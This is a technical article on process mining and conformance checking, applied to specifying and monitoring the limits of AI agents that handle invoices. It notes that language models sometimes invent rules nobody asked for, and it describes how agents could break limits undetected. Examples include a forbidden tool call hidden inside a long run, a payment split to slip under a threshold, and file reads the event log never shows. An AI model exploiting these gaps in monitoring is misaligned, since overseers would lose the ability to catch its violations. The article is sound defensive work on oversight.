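| Response(x, y) | □(x → ◇y) | After every query, a match follows at some point. |
| Precedence(x, y) | □(y → ◆x) | A payment happens only if an approval came before it. |

For example, the precedence formula with "approve" as x and "pay" as y is true for the trace "receive, approve, match, pay", because the approval at position two comes before the payment at position four. It is false for "receive, match, pay", because no approval comes before the payment.

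People easily confuse precedence with response, because "approve, then pay" could mean either. A precedence rule forbids an agent from paying an invoice until someone has approved it, but allows the agent to leave an approved invoice unpaid. A response rule requires the agent to pay every approved invoice, including one that the manager approved by mistake and has since asked the agent not to pay.

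The restriction to finite traces also affects which constraints can be satisfied together. If one response constraint requires a query after every match and another requires a match after every query, an endless trace could satisfy both by alternating forever. A finite trace that contains either activity can't, because the last match or query is never followed by the other. Invoices and agent runs end, so the finite version is the right one. It is also convenient for software, because a program can convert any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the trace one activity at a time and ends in an accepting state only if the trace satisfies the formula.

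A program discovers constraints by filling the templates with every combination of activities and testing each candidate on the log. Five activities already give 20 candidates for each two-activity template, one per ordered pair.

### Support, confidence and vacuous satisfaction

Counting the cases that satisfy a constraint is a poor test by itself. Nobody in the invoice log rejected an invoice, so all 100 cases satisfy the rule "after every rejection, the clerk tells the supplier." They also satisfy the rule that the clerk never tells the supplier after a rejection. A trace satisfies an if-then rule whenever the "if" part never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

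To exclude such cases, process miners identify each constraint's *activation*, which triggers it, and its *target*, which must then hold. For response, the activation is x and the target is a later y. For precedence, the activation is y, the later of the two activities. An existence constraint is active from the start of every trace. Someone has to specify the activation along with the formula, because the formula alone doesn't determine it. As van der Aalst and Carmona show, the response formula is logically equivalent to "either x never happens, or some y happens after which x never does", which has no obvious trigger.

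Two measures follow, here in the version that counts whole cases:

support = cases that activate and satisfy the constraint ÷ all cases

confidence = cases that activate and satisfy the constraint ÷ cases that activate it

Of the 95 cases that contain an approval, 89 have a match first, so the rule "match before approve" has support of 89/100, or 89%, and confidence of 89/95, or 93.7%. A naive count would give 94% because it would also count the five invoices that nobody approved as following the rule.

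Support and confidence do not have standard definitions. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) noted that the literature had two definitions of each measure. Under the definitions in *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020), support is the share of activations that the trace goes on to satisfy, and confidence is that share multiplied by the fraction of traces with an activation. For "match before approve", this swaps the two figures, giving a support of 93.7% and a confidence of 89%. An analyst who sets a 90% confidence threshold would therefore get the rule from one tool but not from another, even with the same log.

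It also matters whether a program counts cases or single events. If an agent makes many payments in one run, counting by case records one violation whether one payment lacked approval or all of them did, while counting by event records each unapproved payment.

### What a threshold keeps

The table applies the case-based measures to eight candidate rules from the invoice log.

| Rule | Cases that activate it | Cases that also satisfy it | Support | Confidence |
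|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match before pay | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Pay at least once | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Payment after every approval | 95 | 95 | 95% | 100% |
| At most one query | 18 | 18 | 18% | 100% |
| At most one payment | 100 | 99 | 99% | 99% |
| Approve before pay | 100 | 95 | 95% | 95% |
| Match before approve | 95 | 89 | 89% | 93.7% |
| At most one match | 100 | 82 | 82% | 82% |

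With a confidence threshold of 100%, the program discards "approve before pay" because people sometimes broke it, and "at most one payment" because one invoice did. The company would probably care about these two rules most. The program keeps "pay at least once", under which an agent could never reject a forged invoice. It also keeps "at most one query", which would stop the agent from asking a second time if the first answer made no sense.

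A threshold of 90% brings back both payment rules, but also "match before approve". That order may be a real control, if the manager relies on the clerk's comparison when approving, or a habit that formed because invoices reach the clerk's desk first. If it is a habit, an agent that requests approval early to save time does no harm, and the rule only slows it down.

A threshold of 95% happens to keep the approval rule and drop the order of matching, but an analyst would have to know already which of the two is a rule to choose that threshold. And if two more of the plain invoices had skipped approval, "approve before pay" would fall to 93.0% and "match before approve" only to 93.5%, so no threshold could keep the approval rule without also keeping the order of matching. Frequency measures how regularly people did something, not whether anyone required it, so it does not separate rules from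 habits.

The more candidate rules there are, the more will fit the log by accident. A place in a Petri net is also a rule, because it prevents some activities until others have happened. Van der Aalst and Carmona calculate that ten activities give over a million candidate places, many of which will fit the log by accident. They compare this to testing so many hypotheses that some seem significant by chance.

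Programs usually prune the list, which can make the accidental rules stricter. When two rules have the same scores and one implies the other, the method van der Aalst and Carmona describe keeps the more restrictive one, because it is more informative about the process. In all 89 cases where a match came before the approval, it came immediately before. The program would therefore replace "match before approve" with "match immediately before approve", and an agent that checked the budget between the two steps would break the new rule.

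A set of rules can also fit the log less well than each rule does alone. "Approve before pay", "match before approve" and "at most one payment" each have more than 90% confidence, but only 88 of the 100 invoices comply with all three. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) addresses this by computing support and confidence for the whole set of rules. It also computes *lift*, which divides support by the product of the probabilities of the activation and the target. A lift near 1 suggests that the two occur together about as often as they would by chance. These statistics are better, and lift may expose some accidental rules, but a firmly established habit will score well on all of them.

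### Learning the conditions at a branch

None of the rules so far includes an amount, although many limits on an agent depend on one. Decision mining tries to learn such conditions from the log. It treats each point where the model branches as a classification problem. Each time a case reached that point provides one training example, with the data known about the case as the input and the branch it took as the answer. A standard algorithm then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the data that predicts the branch.

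In the filtered invoice model, after a clerk matches a case, it goes either to "query" or to "approve". The 88 invoices reached this point 106 times, because the 18 with a query came back to it. Suppose the log also records the difference between the invoice and the purchase order each time. If every difference that led to a query was at least 12 euros, and every other difference was at most 4, the program will learn that large differences lead to queries. It will also choose a limit, perhaps 8 euros, but any limit between 4 and 12 fits the log equally well. The clerks' actual limit could be 5 or 10, so the log doesn't show whether an agent should query a difference of 7 euros.

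The method fails if the log lacks the information behind a decision, for example if a clerk queried an invoice because the supplier sounded evasive on the phone. It also fails if the system overwrites amounts with corrected figures, because all 18 queried invoices will then appear to have matched their orders. If the company changed its limit halfway through the recorded period, the tree may learn a limit between the old and new ones that was never in force.

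A tree that fits perfectly can be just as misleading. If the five unapproved payments were the monthly rent, a decision tree will learn "if the supplier is the landlord, pay without approval", which may well be company policy. If they instead went to five different suppliers, and one clerk handled those five invoices and no others, the tree will learn "if this clerk handles the invoice, pay without approval", with the same accuracy. A manager would see at once that the second rule can't be company policy, but the algorithm has no way to tell.

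### Adding what experts know

Since the missing knowledge is outside the log, several researchers have tried to bring it into discovery from sources such as reference models or the people who run the process. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which an expert describes the process in ordinary language. A language model translates the description into Declare constraints, and a program checks that each one uses a valid template and activities that exist in the log. The program then shows each rule's support and confidence to the expert, who decides which rules to keep. This uses the statistics sensibly, because a low score prompts the expert to reconsider a rule but does not delete it.

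The chosen rules then guide a variant of the inductive miner called IMr. At each step, IMr checks many possible cuts and discards any that would lead to a rule violation no matter how the algorithm continued. It then compares the remaining cuts with the directly-follows graph and picks the best one.

To test the translation, Norouzifar and colleagues wrote 31 rules for three real processes, phrased each rule in three ways and gave the sentences to seven language models. The strongest overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, recovered 95% to 98% of the rules across all settings, while the smallest, GPT-4.1 Nano, recovered between 31% and 62%. The two strongest models also returned rules that were not on the prepared list. These made up 11% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's output in its best setting, which used whole paragraphs and included worked examples in the prompt, and about a quarter of both models'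 output with single sentences. Some of the extra rules may have been harmless, but each would restrict an agent in a way nobody had asked for.

Vague statements were harder. The researchers wrote twelve and told the models to ask if anything was unclear. One statement limited objections to a single occurrence, but the process had two kinds of objection. In nearly every case, o3 either asked a relevant question or returned no rule. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4.1 Nano consistently returned rules anyway. Newer models would probably do better, but an invented rule is hard to notice because it looks as precise as a correct one.

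The most informative test was a case study at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, with a log of 144,046 claims. An expert described the process from memory. The language model o3 generated six follow-up questions and identified an activity in the expert's account that didn't exist. It then produced 18 rules, which hardly improved the discovered process model. According to Norouzifar and colleagues, the description mostly covered things the algorithm could already find in the log or could not enforce.

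The expert then looked at a drawing of the model and objected that it let staff apply one type of block to claims they would later reject, repeat a repayment, and receive an objection before ordering any payment. This feedback led to six new rules and a model that the expert judged more accurate, and another round added a seventh rule. This was one expert and one process, but the difference makes sense, because people describing their work tend to explain what happens and may think of a prohibition only when they see it broken, in practice or in a diagram.

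The study shows two risks of specifying an agent this way. The expert said that a client receives between one and three payments. The templates could express "at least one" and "at most one" but not "at most three", so the expert agreed to "at least one", which dropped the upper limit. The final model also still broke some of the expert's rules. For example, it allowed staff to unblock a claim that nobody had blocked, because the algorithm can lose connections between distant parts of the process. An agent's specification should therefore include the expert's rules themselves rather than rely on a model that the rules helped to produce.

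### When the rules conflict

Rules can conflict, even when they come from the same log. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the invoice log gives the rule "at most one match", which holds in 82 cases. It also gives two rules that hold in all 18 cases with a query: a match must come before every query, and a match must come after every query. Together, the three rules make queries impossible, because each query would require two matches. Invoices without discrepancies can still comply with all three rules, so the conflict may go unnoticed until the agent finds a discrepancy and can't ask about it.

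Process miners call "query" a dead activity in this rule set. Software can detect this by adding the rule "query at least once", combining the automata of all the rules and checking whether any trace satisfies every rule. If no trace satisfies even the original rules, the specification is inconsistent.

In *Logic Mining from Process Logs*, Klimek and Witek (2025) automatically generated specifications and checked them for consistency. They used the inductive miner to get a process tree, translated each sequence, choice, parallel part and loop into temporal-logic formulas, and simplified these to first-order logic so that two theorem provers, E and Vampire, could process them. They tested two small teaching logs and two large real ones, from hospital billing and loan applications, which produced 354 and 361 formulas.

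Every specification from the teaching logs was consistent. The provers also proved that one of them met requirements the researchers had written separately, for example that every registered request ends in either rejection or compensation, but never both. For the other log, which came from a repair service, filtering changed what the specification implied. At a medium noise setting, it implied that every registered item eventually gets a repair, but at the highest setting it no longer did.

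The results on the real logs were worse than the paper's conclusions suggest. The hospital specification was consistent without filtering but contradictory at a noise setting of 0.25, and the loan specification was the reverse. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a prover will confirm any requirement from a contradictory specification. Two of the four requirement tests on the real logs used a contradictory specification, so their success is not evidence that the requirements hold. Of the other two tests, one proved its requirement, and the other showed that its requirement did not follow from the specification.

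Klimek and Witek nevertheless conclude that the approach remains effective for checking behavioural constraints on real logs, but that doesn't follow from these results. The contradictions must come from the translation into formulas or the simplification to first-order logic, because a process tree always allows at least one run. Anyone who uses a prover to show that an agent's specification meets a requirement should first use it to check that the specification allows at least one run.

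## How conformance checking compares behaviour with a model

Once a company has a model of a task, it can compare any trace with that model, whether a clerk or an agent produced it. Process miners call this conformance checking. It produces a list of deviations and usually a score, but a log can score very well and still contain serious violations.

The examples here use the five-place Petri net for invoices: receive, match, query and match again as often as necessary, approve, pay. The net allows 88 of the 100 invoices and rejects the other 12, of which six were approved before matching (variant 3), five were never approved (variant 4) and one was paid twice (variant 5).

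### Token-based replay

Token-based replay was one of the first methods. A program replays each trace on the net, but when a transition can't fire, the program adds the missing token and carries on. It counts the tokens produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining at the end (r). The token that starts the case counts as produced, and the program finishes by consuming one token from the last place. Van der Aalst and Carmona give the formula

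fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

The table replays variant 4, "receive, match, pay", with running totals.

| Step | p | c | m | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | A token goes into *new*. |
| receive | 2 | 1 | 0 | The token moves to *to match*. |
| match | 3 | 2 | 0 | The token moves to *matched*. |
| pay | 4 | 3 | 1 | *Approved* is empty, so the program adds a token there, and "pay" moves it to *paid*. |
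| end | 4 | 4 | 1 | The program takes the token out of *paid*. One token remains in *matched*, so r = 1. |

The fitness is ½ (1 − 1/4) + ½ (1 − 1/4) = 0.75. The program had to add a token to *approved* and found one left over in *matched*, which shows that the trace skipped the approval step between those two places.

Variant 3 scores 0.8 and variant 5 scores 0.833. Each of the twelve invoices has one missing and one remaining token, so the scores differ only because longer traces involve more tokens. If a manager approved one of the five unapproved invoices after the company had paid it, the invoice's score would rise from 0.75 to 0.8. For the whole log, the program adds up the counts before dividing. There are 12 missing tokens among 532 consumed and 12 remaining among 532 produced, which gives a score of 0.977.

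More complicated nets can have silent transitions, which move tokens without any recorded activity, or two transitions with the same name, so one trace can take several routes through the net. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)*, point out that the counts then depend on the route the program happens to take, so the same trace and model can get different scores.

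### Alignments

Most current methods use alignments instead. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) An alignment is the cheapest step-by-step matching of a trace to a run that the model allows. It consists of three kinds of moves:

- a synchronous move, where the trace and the run take the same step;
- a log move, where the trace has a step that the run lacks, such as a second payment;
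- a model move, where the run has a step that the trace lacks, such as an approval that nobody gave.

The standard cost function assigns 0 to a synchronous move and 1 to each log move or model move. It also assigns 0 to silent transitions, because they leave no record.

To find the alignment with the fewest mismatches, a program searches for the shortest path through a graph. Each point in the graph combines the number of events handled with the place that holds the token. Variant 4 has three events, so the number handled can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The net has five places, so the graph has 4 × 5 = 20 points. Suppose the program has handled "receive" and "match", and the token is in *matched*. The next event is "pay", which can't fire from there. The program can skip the event (a log move) or fire "approve" or "query" without an event (a model move). If it fires "approve", "pay" can fire next, and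 the whole path has one mismatch, which is the fewest possible.

Variant 3 has two cheapest alignments, which both cost 2. In the table, a dash marks the missing side of a move.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | receive | approve | match | – | pay |
| First run | receive | – | match | approve | pay |
| Trace | receive | – | approve | match | pay |
| Second run | receive | match | approve | – | pay |

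The first alignment shows the manager approving too early, while the second shows the clerk matching too late. If a program reports only one of them, which person appears to be at fault is arbitrary.

The program calculates a fitness score by dividing the cost by the worst-case cost and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case, nothing matches, so every event is a log move and every step of the model's shortest run is a model move. The shortest run here has four steps.

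| Variant | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain) | 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 |
| 2 (with a query) | 0 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 |
| 3 (approved before matching) | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.75 |
| 4 (never approved) | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.857 |
| 5 (paid twice) | 1 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.889 |

For the whole log, the costs add up to 18 and the worst-case costs to 832, so the fitness is 1 − 18/832, or about 0.978. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) instead describes a log's fitness as the average fitness of its variants, weighted by how often each occurs, which gives 0.977 here. The difference is tiny, but a company comparing scores from two tools should know which formula each uses.

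### Edits and harm

The scores for the twelve invoices count edits, so they don't measure harm. The early approvals, which may be harmless, score worst. A payment without approval scores better, and the double payment scores best. Putting two steps in the right order takes two edits, while adding a missing approval or deleting an extra payment takes one.

Trace length also distorts the fitness score. If a clerk queries an invoice ten times and the company then pays it without approval, the trace has 23 events and needs one edit to match the model, so it scores 0.963. An agent's run can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one forbidden call would barely lower its score.

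Adding violations to a log can even raise its score. The six early approvals score 0.75 on their own, and adding the five unapproved payments raises the score to 0.795 for all eleven invoices. Syring and colleagues show the same effect with token replay, where adding a second trace that doesn't fit raises the fitness from 0.833 to 0.846. They call it debatable whether a good measure may do this, since a trace that nearly fits arguably deserves some credit. That is reasonable when comparing two models of a hospital, but it is a defect when checking whether an agent kept to its limits.

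The usual remedy is to penalise some moves more than others. Suppose the owner of the invoice process sets the penalty for a missing approval at 10 and for an extra payment at 20, and leaves all other penalties at 1. The worst-case penalties also rise, so the scores change as follows.

| | Cost, all moves equal | Fitness | Cost, weighted | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 3 (approved before matching) | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.944 |
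| Variant 4 (never approved) | 1 | 0.857 | 10 | 0.714 |
| Variant 5 (paid twice) | 1 | 0.889 | 20 | 0.643 |
| Whole log | 18 | 0.978 | 82 | 0.978 |

The weights put the individual invoices in a sensible order, but the fitness of the whole log is the same to three decimal places because the weights raised the worst-case cost about as much as the actual cost. A manager who sees only the log's fitness would learn nothing from the weights. The unnormalised costs are more useful because they show that 50 of the 82 points come from the unapproved payments.

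The weights also have an unintended effect. A model move on "approve" now has a weight of 10, which breaks the tie between the two alignments of variant 3. As a result, the program will always report that the clerk matched too late and never that the manager approved too early.

Analysts can't get the weights from the log. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, explain that the weights depend on the business, because some missing activities matter little and others matter a great deal. *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (2022) likewise allows a separate weight for each activity, chosen with domain knowledge, but then uses the standard weights "for simplicity purposes". Many analysts will presumably do the same.

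*Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) describes a better way to set penalties for violating limits on data. An ordinary cost function penalises a value just over the limit as much as one far beyond it. In the paper's example, an analyst interviews a process expert, who says that values up to 40 are still acceptable although not ideal. The penalty then grows gradually with the size of the violation. For invoices, an overpayment of four euros could receive almost no penalty and one of four thousand could receive the full penalty.

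So the owner of the process should set the weights and understand what they imply. Under the weights above, ten invoices with the wrong order of approval are as bad as one double payment, and the owner may disagree. If the company would never accept a double payment, no weight can express that, because in a sum of costs, good behaviour elsewhere can always make up for the violation. Such limits are better written as separate rules that the agent either keeps or breaks.

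### Precision

A model can also have perfect fitness because it allows too much. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) makes this point about a hospital log with 884 variants, and adds that the problem shows only in the precision score. The extreme case is the *flower model*, which allows all activities in any order and any number of times. It fits every case in the invoice log perfectly, but an agent bound by it could perform the steps in any order.

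Precision measures how much of the behaviour a model allows actually occurs in the log. The obvious formula divides the number of different recorded traces by the number of traces the model allows. This fails for the invoice model, because its loop of queries allows infinitely many traces. A common alternative goes through the recorded traces event by event. Before each event, it counts the activities that the model allows next and the activities that ever came next in the log after the same beginning:

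precision = sum of activities recorded next ÷ sum of activities allowed next

An *escaping edge* is an activity that the model allows at some point but that never occurred there. For the 88 invoices that fit the invoice model, there is only one. After a clerk has queried an invoice and matched it again, the model allows another query, but no clerk made one. The sums are 476 and 494, which gives a precision of 0.964. Small changes to the model affect the precision as follows.

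| Model | Precision |
|---|---|
| At most one query per invoice | 1 |
| Invoice model | 0.964 |
| Invoice model with the option to reject after matching | 0.793 |
| Flower model (on all 100 invoices) | 0.333 |

The flower model rightly scores low on precision, but high precision isn't a good goal for an agent's specification. Precision rises to 1 if the agent may not ask a second question, and it falls sharply if the agent may reject a forged invoice, because no clerk in the log rejected one. The measure counts any behaviour missing from the log as excess, including options the agent needs for situations that haven't come up yet.

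The first three figures also cover only the 88 invoices that fit. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) has a similar restriction with token replay, so it reports how much of the log each precision figure covers. Reporting this seems good practice, since the cases left out are the ones that broke the rules.

Models learned from agents' own traces have the same weakness as models of human work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied the inductive miner to records of AI agents fixing software, using websites and serving customers. Fitness was perfect on eight of ten datasets, but precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.46, with an average of 0.25. Another algorithm, the heuristic miner, reached a precision of 0.80 on a telecom support task, which had the most constrained workflow. So a company can easily mine a model that accepts everything its agents have done,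 but the model will usually accept a lot of other behaviour too.

### Generalisation

A model can have high fitness and high precision and still be poor. One that only lists the five recorded variants has perfect fitness and precision, but it would reject an invoice that needs two queries and accept a payment without approval. Process miners therefore also look for generalisation, which Syring and colleagues define as the probability that unseen cases will fit the model.

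A measure has to estimate behaviour in unseen cases from the log. One early proposal compares the number of visits to each state of the process with the number of different activities that followed. In the invoice log, 94 cases begin with "receive, match", and three different activities came next, so a fourth is fairly unlikely. Only six cases begin with "receive, approve". "Match" came next in all six, but that is weak evidence about what would follow in a seventh.

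Researchers don't agree on what generalisation should mean. Some compare the model with the real underlying process instead of the log. This is elegant but requires knowledge of that process. According to Syring and colleagues, earlier experiments found that measures of fitness and precision tend to behave alike, while measures of generalisation differ greatly from one another. They also warn that treating generalisation formally as a probability is unrealistic because processes change over time.

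The estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, and replacing clerks with an agent is a large change to that source. If clerks never did something in ten thousand cases, the next clerk probably won't either, but an agent might do it on the first day.

### Disputes over the measures

A company might want to use precision in a modest way, to confirm that a stricter set of rules really is stricter. Even this doesn't always work. Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, wrote down five axioms that any precision measure should satisfy:

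1. The same log and model always give the same score.
2. If one model allows everything another does and more, and both fit the log, the looser model doesn't score higher.
3. Any model that forbids something scores higher than the flower model.
4. Two models that allow the same traces get the same score, however someone has drawn them.
5. Adding fitting traces to a fitting log doesn't lower the score.

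None of the existing measures satisfied all five of these requirements, obvious as they seem. In one test, Tax and colleagues used a log with a single trace, "a, b, c", and drew the flower model, which places no restriction on the order of activities, in two ways. They scored both drawings with a version of the escaping-edges measure that relies on a single optimal alignment. One scored 0.333 and the other 0.524, because the second contained silent transitions that the program counted as extra states. A third model, which required every trace to start with "a", scored 0.444, so by this measure it was less precise than the second drawing even though it was more restrictive.

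Another measure guesses which events could not have happened at each point, and its results varied slightly each time. Over 20 repetitions, the looser of two models averaged 0.474 and the stricter one 0.464, although the stricter one should have scored higher. The stricter model made a late activity depend on an early one, and the measure couldn't detect that dependency across a long stretch of varied events. An agent's limits often have this form. For example, an approval may come many tool calls before the payment that depends on it.

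Van der Aalst then extended the axioms to 21 propositions covering fitness, precision and generalisation. Syring and colleagues, who marked most of the propositions as widely accepted and the rest as debatable, tested existing measures against them. Most measures failed at least some. For example, adding traces that don't fit the model can change nearly every precision measure's score. The cause varies by measure. Escaping-edges measures replace each such trace with the nearest fitting one, then count the replacement as recorded behaviour.

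Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2018), in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*, responded with new measures and proved that they behave consistently. The measures use entropy rather than trace counts. Entropy reflects how fast the number of possible traces grows as the traces get longer, and this rate is finite even when the model allows infinitely many traces. Precision compares the growth rate of behaviour found in both the log and the model with that of all the behaviour the model allows, so it falls when the model allows more unrecorded behaviour. When Syring and colleagues tested this measure, it satisfied the proposition that removing unrecorded behaviour from the model can't lower precision, and its score stayed the same when they added traces that don't fit the model.

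This settles the question of consistency, at least for that measure, but precision still isn't a measure of safety. A consistent measure will give the invoice model a lower precision when it includes the option to reject, and will do so more reliably than the older measures.

### Checking one rule at a time

Checking Declare constraints one at a time identifies the limit that somebody broke, which a single score for the whole model can't do. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) describes a simple way to check them.

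To check the rule that a match must follow every query, the program reads the trace from the beginning and adds each query to a list of open obligations. When a match occurs, the program clears the list and records the queries on it as fulfilments. Any query still on the list at the end of the trace is a violation. For a precedence rule such as "approve before pay", the program does the same but reads the trace backwards, so each payment stays on the list until the program reaches an approval.

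For each rule and each trace, the program returns the events that fulfilled the rule and the events that violated it. These are the totals for four rules on the invoice log.

| Rule | Events that activate it | Fulfilled | Violated | Invoices it doesn't apply to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before pay | 101 payments | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| A separate approval for every payment | 101 payments | 95 | 6 | 0 |
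| Match before approve | 95 approvals | 89 | 6 | 5 |
| Match after every query | 18 queries | 18 | 0 | 82 |

The second rule uses a stricter Declare template, alternate precedence, which allows no other payment between an approval and the payment that relies on it. It catches the double payment that the first rule misses, but would still allow a second payment if a manager approved the invoice again.

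For each rule, Burattin and colleagues also report a violation ratio and a fulfilment ratio, which are the numbers of violations and fulfilments divided by the number of activations. "Approve before pay" has a violation ratio of 5/101, or about 5%. If nothing in the log activates a rule, both ratios are 0, so a violation ratio of 0 is hard to interpret without the number of activations.

The list of violating events is the most useful part of the report, because someone can look up the five payments and may find that the fault is in the records. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (2026) checked the treatment of COVID-19 patients against Declare rules, such as triage before discharge from the emergency room. Every trace satisfied the core clinical rules. The deviations were mainly emergency visits missing from the log and events with wrong or duplicate times. They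 were more frequent in stays under four hours, where a small shift in a timestamp can reverse the apparent order of events.

If a program checks each rule separately, it reports a single mistake several times when that mistake breaks several rules. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) notes that alignments also work for constraints. The program then looks for the closest trace that satisfies all the rules at once, which gives a single repair instead of a list of violations.

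### Data, time, people and objects

Most research on conformance checking has focused on the order of activities. The literature review *Conformance checking* (2020) counted 31 articles that checked only the order and six that also checked things such as time, roles or costs. Checking whether an agent has stayed within a limit usually requires covering these other things too.

Burattin and colleagues extend Declare by attaching three conditions to each rule. For example, a rule might say that any payment above 10,000 euros needs an approval for at least the amount paid within the previous 30 days. The *activation condition* restricts the rule to payments above 10,000 euros. The *correlation condition* compares the data of the two events, here the approved amount and the paid amount. The *time condition* sets the 30-day limit. A correlation condition can also compare people. To require that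 nobody approves an invoice they registered, an analyst can write that every approval needs an earlier "receive" event by a different person.

A payment of 7,500 euros doesn't activate the 10,000-euro rule, so an agent could avoid the rule by paying a 15,000-euro invoice in two halves. To prevent this, the rule has to refer to the invoice's total.

Alignments can include data too. Van der Aalst and Carmona give the example of a bank that offers a customer 500 euros after an application for 200, although every activity is in the right order. *CoCoMoT* (2021) handles such cases with a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions, and its cost function determines how much a wrong value matters. A follow-up, *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022), describes a standard cost function that gives a skipped step a penalty of 1, plus 1 for every data value the step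 should have written.

Many methods align the order of activities first and check data and roles afterwards, which can miss some violations. In an example from Van der Aalst and Carmona, a bank manager reads a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity. The manager performs no activity in the process, so the event log contains nothing to check. The data-access log shows a manager reading an application, which managers are allowed to do. A program can detect the violation only by combining both logs and finding that no case gave the manager a reason to read the file. An agent with broad access to company records could also read files without a reason in every run, and checking the order of its steps wouldn't reveal this.

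*Object-Centric Alignments* (2023) extends the ordinary algorithm, which assumes a single case identifier, to processes with several types of objects. The bank transfer that paid three invoices should have gone out only when *all* of them had an approval. *Object-Centric Conformance Alignments with Synchronization (Extended Version)* (2023) notes that earlier techniques couldn't express such a rule because they didn't track which objects belonged together. It adds this information to the model, so that a rule can require some or all of the related objects to reach a step together. Its example is a company that bills an order only after delivering its packages.

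Commercial software may be less exact. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) reports that IBM's product checks a group of related objects as one case. If one of two orders breaks the model, the software flags both. It also checks only the sequence of events, not the ratio between types of objects. For the bank transfer, a reviewer would know that something was wrong with the group but would have to find the unapproved invoice by hand.

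### Computing time

Checking individual rules takes little computing time. The running time of Burattin and colleagues' method grows in proportion to the number of traces and rules, and at worst with the square of a trace's length. They tested it on artificial logs of up to five million events.

Alignments can take far longer to compute. Schwanen and van der Aalst proved that finding an optimal alignment is PSPACE-complete for the usual kind of sound Petri net, which has at most one token in each place. For process trees, which the inductive miner produces, the problem is NP-complete. No known method for either class of problem avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe none exists.

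The invoice model is an easy case. It has only one token, and each transition has one place before it and one after it, so the search graph has five points for each position in the trace. Parallel work makes the graph grow exponentially. If an agent has to complete ten independent checks in any order, each check is either done or not done, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each position in the trace.

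Process trees are also easy to check if they contain no parallel parts or if no activity appears in them twice. Giving different steps different names when recording an agent's work helps meet the second condition. Many agents use one general tool, such as "update record", for a dozen purposes, and a model built from those tool names will contain the same activity many times.

Precision measures that rely on alignments can take even longer to compute. When Tax and colleagues tried to compute two such measures for the flower model and a log with one three-step trace, the programs hadn't finished after eight hours because they had to consider many equally good alignments.

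### Cases that are still running

Everything so far assumes that the case has ended. Suppose an agent has received and matched an invoice and is waiting for a manager to approve it. An ordinary alignment counts the missing approval and payment as two deviations, although nothing has gone wrong. A *prefix-alignment* counts neither, because it requires only that the model can still reach its end from the current state.

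Now suppose the agent pays the invoice. The prefix-alignment has a cost of 1 and two possible explanations. Either someone skipped the approval, or the payment was an extra step and the invoice is still waiting for approval. If the manager then approves the invoice, the second explanation still has a cost of 1, but the first now has a cost of 2. *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) explains that the lowest-cost prefix-alignment changes as the trace grows, so the program may have to revise its explanation of earlier events.

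Some methods save time by not reconsidering how they matched earlier events to the model, so they can report deviations that aren't there. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (Schuster and Kolhof, 2021) presents an exact method that stores the graph it has searched so far for each running case. When a new event arrives, the method extends the graph and continues the search from there. If the event fits the model's current state, the method adds a synchronous move and skips the search.

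An exact answer can still be dangerous to act on. In the explanation that needs the fewest edits, the payment of the invoice above was an extra step, so the token is now in *approved* and the model's next step is "pay". If a company used this state to tell the agent what to do next, the agent would pay the invoice a second time.

A checker can also lack the beginning of a case. *I Will Survive* (2022) uses the term "warm starting" for cases that were already under way when the checker began to receive events. If a manager approved an invoice on Friday and the company switched on its checker on Monday, the payment will look unapproved. Limited memory has the same effect, because a stream of events never ends and the checker has to delete some of what it has stored. An invoice that waits three months for payment is an obvious candidate for deletion, along with the record of its approval.

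Individual rules also differ in how soon a program can detect a violation. A payment without an earlier approval violates "approve before pay" immediately, and no later event can change that. If a rule requires a match at some point after each query, the program can only report a missing match as pending until the case ends. With a two-day limit, the program can detect the violation as soon as the limit passes.

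Few organisations seem to check cases this way. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) looked at 41 applications of conformance checking and found that 38 used software but did not run it automatically or in real time, and only two worked in real time. Delayed checking may be tolerable for clerks who handle a few dozen invoices a day, but an agent could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before the next audit. Even a real-time checker of this kind receives the payment event after the payment, so preventing a wrong payment requires a check before the agent's tool call goes through.

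## Deciding which exceptions and variants the specification should allow

The invented invoice log had five variants, so a manager could review all of them in an afternoon. Real logs can have thousands, and a company has to decide which ones its agent may follow.

### How many variants real processes have

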